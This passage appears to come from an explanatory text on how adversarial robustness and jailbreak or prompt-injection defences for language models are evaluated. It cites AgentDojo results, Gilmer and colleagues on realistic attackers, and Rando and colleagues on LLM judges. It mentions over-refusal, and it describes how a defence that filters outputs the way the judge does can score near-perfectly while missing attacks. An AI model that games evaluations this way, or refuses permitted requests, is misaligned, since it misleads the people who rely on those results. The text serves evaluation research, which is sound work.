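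*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises another benchmark, InjecAgent, for reporting attack success without measuring utility. Its own tests, on one part of AgentDojo, show that measuring utility alone is not enough either. Two defences both had 57.5% utility, compared with 65.5% for an undefended agent, but a first round of attacks succeeded in 8% of cases against one defence and in none against the other. After two more rounds, the totals were 75.5% and 30%.

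### Attackers who start with a blank page

The original-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions both need an original input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that real attackers often don't have one. A spammer can design an advertisement from scratch to get past a filter. A malware writer can write any program that does the intended damage, and has no reason to start with a random sample from the defender's data and change it slightly. Someone with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

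The standard formula for adversarial robustness doesn't describe these attacks, because it uses the label of a starting point x and they have no starting point. Without h(x) or c(x) to compare with, only the error-region condition, h(x') ≠ c(x'), still makes sense, and it no longer has a perturbation budget. The missing budget matters less for spam than it would for photographs, because a message that delivers the advertisement is spam however the sender wrote it.

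Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Papers often mention a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with fallen signs anyway. Some attackers, such as a pirate streaming a boxing match, do have to preserve existing content, but the pirate's viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. Gilmer and colleagues object to presenting small changes as a security problem without a realistic attacker, but not to studying them for other reasons.

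The same criticism applies to using a chatbot's response to a plain request as the baseline. The tester writes the plain request for comparison, but someone who wants harmful help may never write it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a successful attack is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A tester has to decide what counts as harmful instead of checking for a wrong label, and researchers often leave that decision to another language model. Many of these judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a success. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

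Some researchers reply that jailbreaks are the simpler problem. An image classifier should answer "cat" for some pictures and not others, but a chatbot should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the prompt. On this view, a tester can judge the output without knowing the original request. Rando and colleagues answer that it is still hard to define everything a chatbot must never say, since harmful knowledge can take many forms and someone can assemble it from individually harmless answers. The reply also doesn't cover refusals, because a tester needs the request to judge whether a refusal was justified.

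A fixed comparison remains useful even if it doesn't match what attackers do. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, because researchers can then repeat a test and compare methods. They regard robustness to small image changes as necessary for security but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences against such changes that later researchers showed to be weaker than first reported. The later researchers could show this because they used the same rules.

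A similar test for chatbots would have to fix the list of requests, the number of attempts and the rule for judging success, and include harmless requests to catch over-refusal. It would also have to use the same version of the model each time, which outside researchers often can't ensure. Companies update many chatbots without announcing it, so the same test may give a different result a month later.
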